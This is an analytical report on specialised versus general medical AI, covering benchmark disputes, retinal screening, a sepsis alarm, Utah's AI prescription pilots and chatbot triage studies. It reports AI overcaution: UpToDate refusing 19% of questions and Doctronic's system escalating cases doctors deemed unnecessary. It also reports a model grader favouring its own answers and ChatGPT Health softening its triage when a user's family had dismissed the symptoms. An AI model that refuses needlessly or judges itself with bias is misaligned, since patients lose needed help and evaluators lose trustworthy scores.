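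The argument for specialisation is that even an enormous collection of text contains few documents about any one rare disease, so a general model may be unable to recall the right case report if it appeared only once in the training data. A system that looks up the report doesn't need to have memorised it. Looking up sources also reduces invented references. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, checked all 4,979 citations that OpenEvidence gave in reply to 150 prompts and confirmed none as fabricated. They did not check whether the references supported the tool's answers.

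Specialised training can help too, particularly in areas where general models have had little training. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* reports that MedGemma, a family of models for medical text and images, beat much larger general models on medical image tasks. MedGemma scored only slightly lower on general tests than the models it was built from.

### From small clinical models to prompted general ones

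In early 2023, specialised models often outperformed general ones. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (Lehman et al., 2023) compared 12 language models on tasks involving clinical text. Small models trained on patient records beat much larger general models that were given only a prompt and a few examples.

In 2023 Bloomberg announced BloombergGPT, a 50-billion-parameter model trained on a mixture of financial and general text. It beat general models of similar size on financial tasks. Within months, *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (2023) reported that OpenAI's GPT-4 did better on several of the same tests without special training in finance.

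In medicine, *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* describes Medprompt, a method that chose relevant examples for each question, had a general model reason in steps, and combined its answers across different orderings of the multiple-choice options. With Medprompt, the general model matched or exceeded medically trained models on standard tests. *OpenMedLM* reports that for open-source models, prompting could also outperform medical fine-tuning.

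Specialised systems still outperformed general models in some comparisons. *GastroGPT* tested a model customised for gastroenterology on ten simulated cases that varied in how common they were. Specialists gave it an average of 8.1 out of 10, compared with 7.0 for Claude, 5.7 for Google's Bard and 5.2 for GPT-4. Ten cases are too few to separate the effect of rarity from other differences between the cases, and all three general models are now obsolete.

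### The study that favoured general models

Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues reported in December 2025, in *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, that three general models did better than two tools for clinicians, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. In June 2026, *Nature Medicine* published a revised version with newer models as *General-purpose large language models outperform specialized clinical AI tools on medical benchmarks*.

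The revised study used three sets of questions. MedQA contains multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations, uses a grader to score each answer against criteria written by physicians. The third set was 100 questions that clinicians at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, had asked its secure version of GPT during their work. Twelve clinicians rated the answers to this third set from 1 to 4 without knowing which system had written them. The table combines scores from TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* and the journal's published *Peer Review File*.

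| System | 500 MedQA questions | 500 HealthBench items (out of 100) | 100 clinicians' questions (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 | 3.17 |
| Google AI Overview | Not tested | Not tested | 3.27 |

All 12 clinicians ranked the general models above the specialised tools. The systems did not differ significantly in how often they gave harmful or invented content. OpenEvidence scored lowest on clarity, at 2.84, and the researchers concluded that its weakness was communication rather than knowledge. The raters' notes on poor answers only partly support this conclusion. Raters recorded four factual errors for OpenEvidence, about the same as for GPT-5.2 and Claude, but also 12 omissions of safety-critical information,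 compared with four for each of those models. The notes were optional, so these counts are only a rough guide.

UpToDate refused 19% of the questions, while the three general models and OpenEvidence refused 1% to 3%. If the raters gave every refusal the lowest mark, UpToDate's remaining answers must have averaged about 3.7, as high as Gemini's. Scoring refusals as bad answers penalises cautious tools, which matters most on unusual questions, where caution is most useful.

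### What the reviewers and the companies objected to

The first submission had no human ratings. An OpenAI model graded the answers to OpenAI's benchmark, on which another OpenAI model came first. One reviewer called this "unavoidable epistemic circularity" and said the general models might have seen both public benchmarks during training. The reviewer also objected that the researchers had queried the general models through programming interfaces but typed questions into the specialised tools' websites, where hidden settings could affect the answers.

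The researchers responded by adding the 100 clinicians' questions, which had never been public. They also replaced the single grader with a panel, but it consisted of the same three general models they were testing. They eventually agreed to treat the clinicians' ratings as their main evidence.

The timing of the tests also favoured the general models. The researchers queried them in February 2026, but OpenEvidence's answers to the two public benchmarks dated from September 2025 and UpToDate's from November 2025. The researchers collected new answers from both tools only for the clinicians' questions.

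Spichak (2026) reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and a public apology. The company said the researchers had wanted access to its software to help build a competing product, and had published the paper after it refused. Eric Oermann, one of the authors, replied that they stood by the study and had disclosed their interests as the journal and their institution required. UpToDate's maker criticised the study for using a small sample that others could not reproduce and for lacking a rigorous clinical standard for correct answers.

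OpenEvidence had a fair point about contamination, but it has used the same kind of test in its own publicity. Kucharski writes in *Benchmark bickering* that the company advertised a perfect score on the US licensing exam in 2025. Bruce (2026) reports in *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* that it announced a perfect score on MedQA in September 2026, three months after criticising the study for using MedQA. That model is newer than any version of OpenEvidence in the June studies described here.

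### The study that favoured OpenEvidence

Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, reached the opposite result the same month. They used 620 questions that doctors had put to OpenEvidence in one week of June. For each question, a doctor in the relevant specialty saw unlabelled answers from two of four systems and judged which was better. In all, 149 doctors made 1,156 comparisons.

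The main measure was the win difference, the percentage of comparisons a system won minus the percentage it lost. On accuracy, for example, OpenEvidence beat GPT-5.5 in 45.0% of their comparisons and lost in 14.7%; the rest were ties. The table gives each system's win difference against the other three, in percentage points.

| | OpenEvidence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
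| Accuracy | +24.7 | −21.1 | −1.5 | −2.1 |
| Clinical usefulness | +29.6 | −19.4 | −13.7 | +3.5 |
| Quality of sources | +38.8 | −22.1 | −14.1 | −2.7 |
| Accuracy, counting only "much better" as a win | +9.6 | −12.6 | +2.8 | +0.2 |
| Accuracy when its answer was the longer one | +35.9 | +2.1 | +7.1 | +6.1 |
| Accuracy when its answer was the shorter one | +17.2 | −23.2 | −20.9 | −25.5 |
| Accuracy on HealthBench questions | +14.1 | −8.0 | −9.1 | −2.9 |

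OpenEvidence supplied the study's questions, helped plan the data collection, emailed the survey to 12,000 doctors and paid those who took part. Only 1.2% of the doctors it contacted completed the survey, and about half of them already had OpenEvidence accounts. None of the researchers is affiliated with the company, and they fixed the statistical analysis in advance and ran it without knowing which system was which. Among doctors without accounts, OpenEvidence's lead on accuracy was smaller but still 22.6 points.

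### Why the two studies disagree

Gemini 3.1 Pro was tested in both studies and finished ahead of OpenEvidence in one and behind it in the other, so newer general models can't explain the reversal. OpenEvidence may have improved between February and June.

Each study took its questions from users of a different product, and the kind of system those users had chosen ranked first. Doctors may choose a tool according to the question. Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programmes and had no part in the NYU study, told Spichak that he looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence but takes tricky cases to a general model. If other doctors do the same, questions from OpenEvidence's users will include too few difficult cases.

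The source of the questions doesn't fully explain the different results, because OpenEvidence did badly on HealthBench in one study and came first on it in the other. The two HealthBench tests differed mainly in who judged the answers. In the NYU study, general models applied fixed criteria, while Feng and colleagues asked specialists to compare two answers directly. They also had three general models repeat the specialists' comparisons on the main set of questions. The models usually ranked the same system first as the specialists did but ordered the others differently, and GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers. These results cast doubt on the NYU study's HealthBench scores, but not on its clinicians' ratings.

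The two groups of human raters also judged some different qualities. The NYU clinicians rated clarity, where OpenEvidence was weakest, while the specialists rated sources and ease of checking, which suit a tool built around citations. The specialists also saw all answers in a uniform format, whereas the clinicians saw each system's own formatting. Both groups rated correctness, so these differences can't fully explain why their results differed.

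Answer length explains some of GPT-5.5's poor result. The model gave the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons, and when it gave the longer one, it won on accuracy about as often as it lost. OpenEvidence won even with shorter answers, so length doesn't explain its lead.

Feng and colleagues have the stronger evidence on accuracy because they used far more raters and matched them to the subject. Matching is especially important for rare conditions, where a doctor from another specialty may not notice a mistake. The NYU study was less dependent on the companies whose products it tested. The general models in the June study had only limited instructions for clinical use, and Medprompt's results suggest that better instructions could have narrowed the gap.

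Companies' comparisons tend to favour their own products. Wolters Kluwer (2026), which makes UpToDate, reports that its tool omitted significantly less than general models did. Doximity's *Physician Ratings of Clinical AI Tools* (2026) favours Doximity's tool, although in 67% of comparisons doctors rated the preferred answer only "nearly the same" or a "bit better". Doximity expected such small differences because the tools rely on comparable underlying language models. If so, studies that compare specialised tools with general ones are often comparing different sources, instructions and formats added to similar models.

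### What these averages say about rare cases

Neither June study reports results by how common a condition is, and their samples would be too small to do so reliably. If 5% of the questions in each study concerned rare conditions, the NYU set would contain five such questions and the OpenEvidence set would contain 31. Those 31 would give about 37 comparisons involving OpenEvidence, and the margin of error on its win difference would be about 23 points either way, nearly as large as its lead on accuracy.

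A system can also have higher average accuracy but do worse on rare cases. Suppose a specialised tool answers 94% of common questions and 45% of rare ones correctly, while a general model answers 92% and 60%. If 5% of questions are rare, the specialised tool is more accurate overall but makes over a third more mistakes on the rare ones.

The OpenEvidence study excluded follow-up questions and questions in languages other than English, and used a model to lightly reword the rest, which probably removed some unusual inputs. However, it sampled 100 questions from each of 36 specialties before sending any to raters, so small specialties had a larger share than in ordinary traffic. One published example is about hereditary spherocytosis, an uncommon blood disorder, and another is about the size that separates a lung nodule from a mass.

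*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study from China, tested eight general models and two medical systems, OpenEvidence and Baichuan-M4. The medical systems had the two highest overall scores. OpenEvidence ranked seventh, with a score of 0.363 out of 1, on 852 standard scenarios that stated the clinical question and supplied the necessary facts. It ranked first, with 0.447, on 365 scenarios built from laboratory reports, where systems had to recognise the problem themselves.

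Performance on those reports varied widely by condition. OpenEvidence led in five of 13 laboratory categories, Baichuan-M4 in four and general models in the other four. The average score for autoimmune diseases was 0.023, but that category had only six items, and the researchers treat results for single diseases as descriptive. OpenEvidence's first place shows at most that specialisation can help when a case arrives without a clear question, since an unusual format isn't the same as a rare disease. The materials were in Chinese, and the researchers used OpenEvidence through its website, unlike the other systems. They warn against generalising about medical systems from two examples.

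### Tests on rare diseases

Benchmarks made up entirely of rare diseases avoid the problem of averages. They show that rarity is still hard for general models:

| Benchmark | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| House M.D. | 176 diagnoses from a television drama | Four general models got 16% to 39% right |
| MIMIC-RD | 145 real hospital patients | Leading models performed poorly |
| Chinese models | One common lung disease and one rare disease | Four models did well on the common disease but much worse, and less consistently, on the rare one |

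*Evaluating Large Language Models on Rare Disease Diagnosis* (Gupta, Sridhar and colleagues, 2025) introduced the television benchmark, on which newer models were 2.3 times as accurate as older ones. The models came from 2025 or earlier and included small, cheap versions, so current systems would probably score higher. Fans have discussed every episode online, so a model may reproduce a diagnosis from its training data instead of working it out.

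*MIMIC-RD (2026)* is closer to medical practice. It argues that published case studies are too tidy, and that tests based on billing codes miss many rare diseases because these often have no code of their own. It therefore used a language model to search hospital notes for rare diseases and four medical annotators to confirm what the model found. In the Chinese comparison, *Stepwise Diagnostic Evaluation of Chinese Large Language Models*, the models diagnosed the rare disease more accurately when given more clinical information, but they still had trouble weighing the evidence when they had all of it.

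The breadth of general models seems to help them handle unusual wording. Chimirri, Caufield and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent performance of large language models in rare disease diagnosis*, found similar performance across ten languages in 4,917 cases. A narrow English-language system might not perform as consistently across languages, although consistent performance can still be mediocre.

The clearest result in favour of specialisation comes from tools, first built before language models, that match a patient's signs against databases of known diseases. Reese, Chimirri and colleagues (2026) found in *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy* that these tools still diagnosed rare diseases more accurately than language models did. A database can give a disease with ten known patients its own full entry, whereas a language model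 learns more about diseases that people write about more often. But the tools need signs in a standard form, so they depend on someone recognising and recording the right ones.

Newer systems try to combine the two approaches. *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis (2025)* describes RareSeek-R1, a version of the general model DeepSeek-R1 trained on rare-disease records and worked examples of diagnosis, and connected to a structured store of medical knowledge. Its developers wanted to add knowledge of rare diseases without losing the general model's command of language. They describe the results of earlier attempts to use language models for rare diseases as mixed and often contradictory. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases*, similarly call the evidence fragmented.

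To isolate the effect of specialisation, researchers would need to test one underlying model with and without the specialised training and sources, on separate sets of common and rare cases. If specialisation raised true accuracy on rare cases from 60% to 70%, a study that used different cases for each version would need about 350 rare cases per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is more than twice as many as MIMIC-RD contains. Feng and colleagues have published their questions, answers and ratings, so other researchers could start by labelling each question by how common the condition is.

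## Evidence from medicine

Medical AI products range from software that reads one kind of photograph to chatbots that accept any question about health. The studies below are ordered from the narrowest use to the most open. They differ in patients, tasks and definitions of failure, so their figures can't be compared directly.

### Screening eyes for diabetic damage

IDx-DR examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage that can lead to blindness. In 2018 it became the first AI system that the FDA authorised to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the image. It is intended for adults aged 22 or over who have diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. Before the system looks for disease, a separate algorithm checks whether the four photographs are good enough. If they aren't, the operator can take new ones or widen the patient's pupils with eye drops.

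*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) enrolled 900 patients at ten primary care sites and compared IDx-DR's results with expert readings of more detailed images. Some of the researchers worked for the company that makes IDx-DR. The system detected the disease in 87.2% of patients who had it (sensitivity) and cleared 90.7% of those who did not (specificity). It gave a result for 819 of the 852 patients who had an expert reading, or 96.1%.

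Ten of the 33 patients without a result had the disease. Among the patients it graded, the system missed 25 of 198 cases, or 13%. If those 33 had gone home without further tests, the clinics would have missed 35 of 208 cases, or 17%. If all 33 had seen an eye specialist, the clinics would have missed 25 of 208, or 12%. So the quality check protects patients only if somebody follows up with the patients it rejects.

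The check also doesn't test for other diseases. Eleven patients had an enlarged optic disc cup, which can be a sign of glaucoma, and the system didn't flag six of them. It wasn't built to find glaucoma, but a patient who hears that the scan was clear may not know that.

Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, tried the system on 875 patients at a German diabetes hospital and got far fewer results:

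| | US trial | German hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a result | 96.1% | 63.4% |
| Patients without a result | 3.9% | 36.6% |
| Pupil-widening drops | Needed for 23.6% of patients | Not used |
| New photographs after a rejection | Allowed | Not allowed |

The German researchers ruled out drops and repeat photographs because they wanted a procedure that would work without an eye doctor present. Their patients were also different, ranging in age from 8 to 92, and some had already been treated for retinopathy, which would put them outside the American intended use.

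Some groups of patients were less likely to get a result. Patients with a result were 46 years old on average, while those without one were over 60. Only 32% of patients with pupils narrower than 3 mm got a result. Staff couldn't obtain a full set of photographs for 37% of the 63 patients with severe retinopathy in the left eye, compared with 10.5% of all patients. Abstention rates can therefore be highest among the people who most need the test.

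When the system gave a result, it detected 94.4% of severe cases. It overstated the severity of the disease in 41.0% of graded patients and understated it in 4.8%. Overstating severity is the safer error, but it sends more people to specialists. Most of the rejected photographs were probably of poor quality, since ophthalmologists disagreed with the software's rejection for only 5.1% of all available images. With practice, one medical student reduced the share of photographs that the system rejected from 46.9% on the first day to zero on the fourth, but the share rose to 18.8% after a break of more than six months.

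Measured sensitivity also depends on the reference standard. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, a review, describes a Dutch test in which IDx-DR's sensitivity for retinopathy that needs referral was 91% under one set of grading criteria and 68% under another.

Google had similar trouble with its own retinopathy system in Thailand. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede et al., 2020) is an observational study of its use at 11 clinics. In the first six months, the system rejected 21% of 1,838 images. Many nurses worked in rooms they couldn't darken, and the system required high-quality images. A patient whose image was rejected was supposed to see a specialist at another site on another day, even if the nurse saw no sign of disease in the photograph.

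In all three settings, the input check replaced possible wrong answers with refusals. That is probably the right trade-off for a disease that can cause blindness, but it sends the refused cases to specialists, whose shortage is one of the main reasons for automating the screening.

### A sepsis alarm at a new hospital

The Epic Sepsis Model has a single task, estimating whether a hospital patient is developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It produces a score from a fixed set of inputs in the patient's electronic record. Epic, a medical records company, developed the model on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems.

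*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model gave a randomly chosen stay with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen stay without it 63% of the time, compared with the 76% to 83% Epic had reported. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model caught 33% of the sepsis cases and missed 1,709. It still raised alerts for 18% of all stays, and only 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis.

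This model's inputs were ordinary vital signs, test results and other items from the record, but the patients and the way the hospital recorded their care differed from those in the development data. The model also had no quality check like the retinal system's, so it scored every patient and its failures looked like normal output. A hospital could discover these failures only by comparing the scores with what later happened to its patients, as the Michigan researchers did.

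Part of the gap may exist because Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, while the Michigan team used clinical criteria. Epic objected that the study didn't reflect the tuning hospitals do before using the model. It later overhauled the model and recommended that hospitals train it on their own data. Training on local data addresses differences between hospitals, but each hospital's patients and record-keeping will keep changing afterward.

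### Utah's prescription pilots

Language models can also work within tight limits, and Utah is testing this with prescriptions. Utah law lets the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy suspend particular rules for a company for a trial period. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) names four such pilots as of October 2026, run by Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI.

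Doctronic's system, which started in January, renews prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that it covers 191 common drugs, including psychiatric medication and birth control, and that the company excluded injectable drugs. The system may not start a new drug, change a treatment or handle controlled substances. A chatbot confirms the patient's identity, checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription and asks about the patient's history. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), it must also ask about side effects, allergies, other drugs and whether the treatment still works. If a case is complex or the information conflicts, it must pass the patient to a doctor.

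In the pilot's current first phase, a doctor approves every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. Over the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%, for reasons that included complications and the need for new lab tests, as ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations* explains. Applied to 1,000 requests, the published percentages work out as follows:

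| AI's decision | Doctors' judgment | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | The first doctor agreed | 655 |
| Renew | The first doctor wanted more information, but a second would have renewed | 43 |
| Renew | Neither doctor would have renewed without more information | 22 |
| Escalate | The doctor agreed | 193 |
| Escalate | The doctor thought the AI overly cautious | 87 |

Unnecessary escalations (87) outnumbered renewals that neither doctor supported (22) by about four to one. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more. This would reduce unnecessary escalations but could also increase unsupported renewals, and the published figures are not enough to estimate by how much.

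These figures probably overstate the system's performance. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and automation bias may have made them more likely to accept its recommendations. A second doctor looked at a renewal only when the first had objected, so the second review could only raise the agreement rate. The sample was also small. The state has begun an independent review.

After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page said that nobody had reported a serious safety incident, and that disagreements between the AI and doctors ranged from no risk to "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers who deliberately attacked the system had found potential vulnerabilities, which the office thought unlikely to harm typical users. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, only anecdotes about round-the-clock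 access and help in several languages.

### Objections to the pilots

Eleven of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state in April to suspend Doctronic's prescription-renewal pilot immediately. They argued that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision in which a doctor adjusts doses and checks for side effects and new drug interactions. They said patients who skip this review may stay on outdated treatment for years. They also objected that they learned of the program only after it launched. The state declined to suspend the pilot because doctors were still reviewing every renewal, but it has since set up a joint working group with the board.

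The board's argument is partly about what the system can observe. Fixed questions ensure that every patient is asked about allergies, but a patient may not know that a recent kidney test shows that the usual dose is unsafe. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether the pilot should require access to the patient's health record. It weighed the advantages of access against the information American clinicians usually have when they renew a prescription. This comparison is reasonable because a busy clinic may not check the whole record either.

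Federal law is another open issue. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that some experts think the system needs FDA oversight, and that Doctronic's executives wouldn't say whether they had sought the agency's permission. The company considers its AI part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate.

The planned stages also cover too few patients to rule out rare serious errors. Under the plan described in Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, doctors review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. If the first 250 patients had no serious errors, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the error rate at 1.2%. If all 1,250 had none, the limit would fall to 0.24%, which would still allow 240 serious errors in 100,000 renewals. Fierce Healthcare instead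 describes the second phase as a check on 10% of cases, which would give an isolated error a 90% chance of escaping review.

### New prescriptions for acne

Nolla Health's pilot, which began on October 5, 2026, goes further than Doctronic's because the AI issues first prescriptions, but its scope is much narrower. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that the AI prescribes topical drugs for mild to moderate acne and that staff clinicians handle anything else. Patients, who must be adults, answer a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles.

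In Nolla's AI prescription program in Utah, two doctors independently approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. After that, the AI prescribes directly, and a doctor reviews every case at least weekly until the 500th patient. For the last stage, ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) reports that doctors review a 10% sample each month, while Becker's Hospital Review reports a weekly sample. Doctors also review every case that involves an escalation or a side effect. To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

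The early stages last at least 12 weeks in total, so the pilot can't reach its final stage before late December. A first stage with no serious events would put their rate below 3%, and 500 patients with no serious events would put it below 0.6%. Those are weak limits, but the short list of permitted drugs does more for safety than the sample size, because a wrong cream is usually less harmful than a wrong heart drug. A rare skin disease that resembles acne could still go untreated while the patient waits for the cream to work. Nolla's weekly check-ins should catch some of these cases, because patients who don't improve move on to a clinician.

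The state also put some of the risk on the company. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's 2026 agreement with Nolla (*Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*) lasts 12 months and covers only the services in Nolla's proposal. It bars Nolla from using its user terms to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's outputs. This gives Nolla a reason to care about harms too rare to measure in the pilot.

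### Chatbots and members of the public

An open-ended chatbot has no fixed questionnaire, so it depends on users to mention what matters. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean et al., 2026) tested how well this works. The study gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek, from self-care to an ambulance. Some participants used one of three language models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home.

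| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People who used a chatbot did no better than the control group. Many left out important symptoms, and others didn't act on a correct suggestion in the model's reply. Small differences in wording also changed the advice. Two participants described the same kind of brain haemorrhage in similar terms, but one received advice from the model to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

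The models in this trial are now old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. The participants were also acting out a scenario, and someone with real pain might describe it more fully. But the result shows a weakness in tests that give a model a complete, well-written case. The scenarios weren't especially rare, yet the partial descriptions the models received were harder than the full scenarios. Doctronic's fixed questions reduce this problem for renewals, where the designers know in advance what to ask, but no single questionnaire could do the same for every complaint that people bring to ChatGPT.

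In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a section of ChatGPT that answers health questions and can connect to medical records. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy et al., 2026) tested it on 60 cases written by clinicians. Each case had 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and sex, for a total of 960 responses. In 52% of the emergencies, ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care than doctors had judged necessary.

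The system recognised textbook emergencies such as stroke and severe allergic reactions. But in some cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, and of approaching respiratory failure, it mistakenly suggested seeing a doctor within a day or two. In borderline cases, it was much more likely to change its recommendation if the description mentioned that family or friends had played down the symptoms. It also showed messages about suicide crisis lines inconsistently.

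OpenAI replied that it welcomes independent research and keeps updating the model, but that the study didn't reflect how people typically use the product. That objection is fair for the 52% figure, since the researchers chose the cases, but it doesn't explain why the product handled some emergencies so much better than others.

### Harm from what an answer leaves out

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, measured how often an AI's advice could seriously hurt a patient if a doctor followed it as a complete plan. They have since updated the study with models from 2026. They rebuilt 100 questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists, so that nobody could identify the patients. For each case, three physicians rated a long list of possible actions from 1 to 9. Omitting an action that all three rated 9, or recommending one that all three rated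 1, counts as a potential severe harm.

Across 20 language models and four clinical tools that look up medical sources, the share of cases with potential for severe harm ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. One case involved a woman with advanced melanoma who had reacted severely to an infusion of a cancer drug and wanted to continue. GPT-5.5 recommended holding the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, recommended giving the next dose with preventive medication and a slower infusion.

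The researchers also scored a policy of doing nothing, which had potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any of the AI systems. A narrowly scoped product has the same effect when it refuses a case and nobody follows up. If a product refused a representative fifth of these cases and the patients got no other help, the refusals alone would create potential for severe harm in about 7% of all cases, more than twice the best system's total.

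*IatroBench* (2026) found the same imbalance in a different set of tests, where all six models had higher average scores for harm by omission than for harm by commission. The scores were 0.79 and 0.16 for Claude Opus, and 1.13 and 0.09 for GPT-5.2. Opus also graded the answers and may have favoured its own. Under a stricter preregistered analysis, the result held for five of the six models but was not clear for GPT-5.2.

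Wu and colleagues tested robustness more directly than most medical studies do. For each case, specialists chose ten changes that shouldn't alter the right advice, such as adding to the patient's medical history. Every system did worse on the changed cases, though the clinical tools' performance dropped less than the general models'. The clinical tools also had the lowest rates of severe errors overall, which agrees with the OpenEvidence study in the previous section but not with the NYU study.

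AI systems that look up sources are limited when no relevant source exists. *Answering real-world clinical questions using large language model based systems* (Low, Jackson and colleagues, 2024) describes an older test in which OpenEvidence gave relevant, evidence-based answers to 37% of the questions that published studies addressed and 8.7% of the questions that no published study addressed. However, the lead researchers worked for a competitor, and the raters knew which system had produced each answer.

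The NOHARM study graded answers strictly. An action that an answer implied but didn't state often counted as an omission, and many omissions concerned counselling or follow-up that a doctor might have added anyway. The researchers warn that their rates don't estimate how often patients come to harm. The cases came from outpatient consultations that had puzzled a primary care doctor, so they are harder than ordinary visits but less urgent than hospital emergencies.

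### Doctors who use AI

The same researchers tested whether doctors would supply what an AI leaves out, using 101 physicians in the United States. Each wrote plans for six cases: two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. The physicians scored higher with access to AI than without it, but still lower than leading models did alone. Those who used the assistant exchanged fewer than two messages with it per case on average, and they often left its good suggestions out of their plans. If they had added all its suggestions to their own, they would have scored higher than either they or the assistant did.

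Doctors had some of the same trouble as the public did in the British trial. A good recommendation appeared on the screen, but the final decision didn't reflect it.

Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, uses a tool called AI Consult, built on a general-purpose OpenAI model. It reads the clinician's notes during the visit without being asked, and shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for a possible concern and red for a serious one. The clinician makes the decision. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool at 15 clinics. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool.

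This is some of the best evidence of benefit because it comes from routine care with real patients. However, OpenAI helped run the study, which found no significant difference in how patients said they were doing afterwards. Clinicians also ignored many red warnings at first, and Penda had to train and coach them before the tool made much difference. Reviewers judged errors from written notes, so a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes could look slightly better than it is.

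AI Consult is a general model in a fairly narrow role. Patients can arrive with any illness, so the range of medical topics is almost as wide as ChatGPT Health's. But trained staff write the input, the signal has three levels, and a clinician has already examined the patient. If the tool misses a rare disease, the patient gets the care the clinic would have given without it, provided a green light doesn't make the clinician less careful.

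### What a fair comparison would need

None of these studies shows that a narrow product is safer than an open one for the same patient. IDx-DR's 87.2% sensitivity and ChatGPT Health's 52% error rate on emergencies aren't comparable, because they were measured on different diseases and mixes of cases, with different definitions of an error. Someone with chest pain can't get any advice from IDx-DR, good or bad.

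A fair comparison would track outcomes for everyone who seeks help for a given problem, including people the product turns away. The American IDx-DR trial came close, since it reported how many patients got no result and how many of those were ill. The Utah figures don't yet include what happened to patients after an escalation, such as whether any ran out of medicine while waiting for a doctor.

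Judging a screening system also requires comparing it with a realistic alternative. Abràmoff and colleagues note that fewer than half of people with diabetes get their eyes checked as often as they should, and that ophthalmologists in earlier studies detected between 33% and 73% of cases when they examined eyes by hand. A system that misses 13% of cases may therefore prevent a good deal of blindness, but it would make care worse in a clinic where every patient already has expert photographs taken each year.

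Prescription renewals would be a good setting for comparing narrow and general products, because both could do the job. Researchers could randomly assign patients to a system like Doctronic's, to a general assistant with the same pharmacy data and on-call doctors, or to their usual clinic. After six months, they could compare drug reactions, gaps in treatment and missed dose changes. The trial should overrepresent patients who have unusual conditions or take many drugs, since the products are most likely to differ for these patients.

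Such a trial would need about 23,500 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a serious error rate of 0.2% from one of 0.1%. That is nearly 19 times as many as the first two phases of Doctronic's pilot were planned to cover, but a state about to open the service to everyone could recruit enough patients by admitting them in random order and following those still waiting.

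## Evidence from finance

Banks relied on narrow models long before chatbots existed. A credit-scoring model takes only a fixed list of facts about a borrower, such as missed payments and current debts, and estimates how likely the borrower is to default. The rare event that most reduces its accuracy is usually a change in the economy, after which borrowers with ordinary records no longer behave as they used to.

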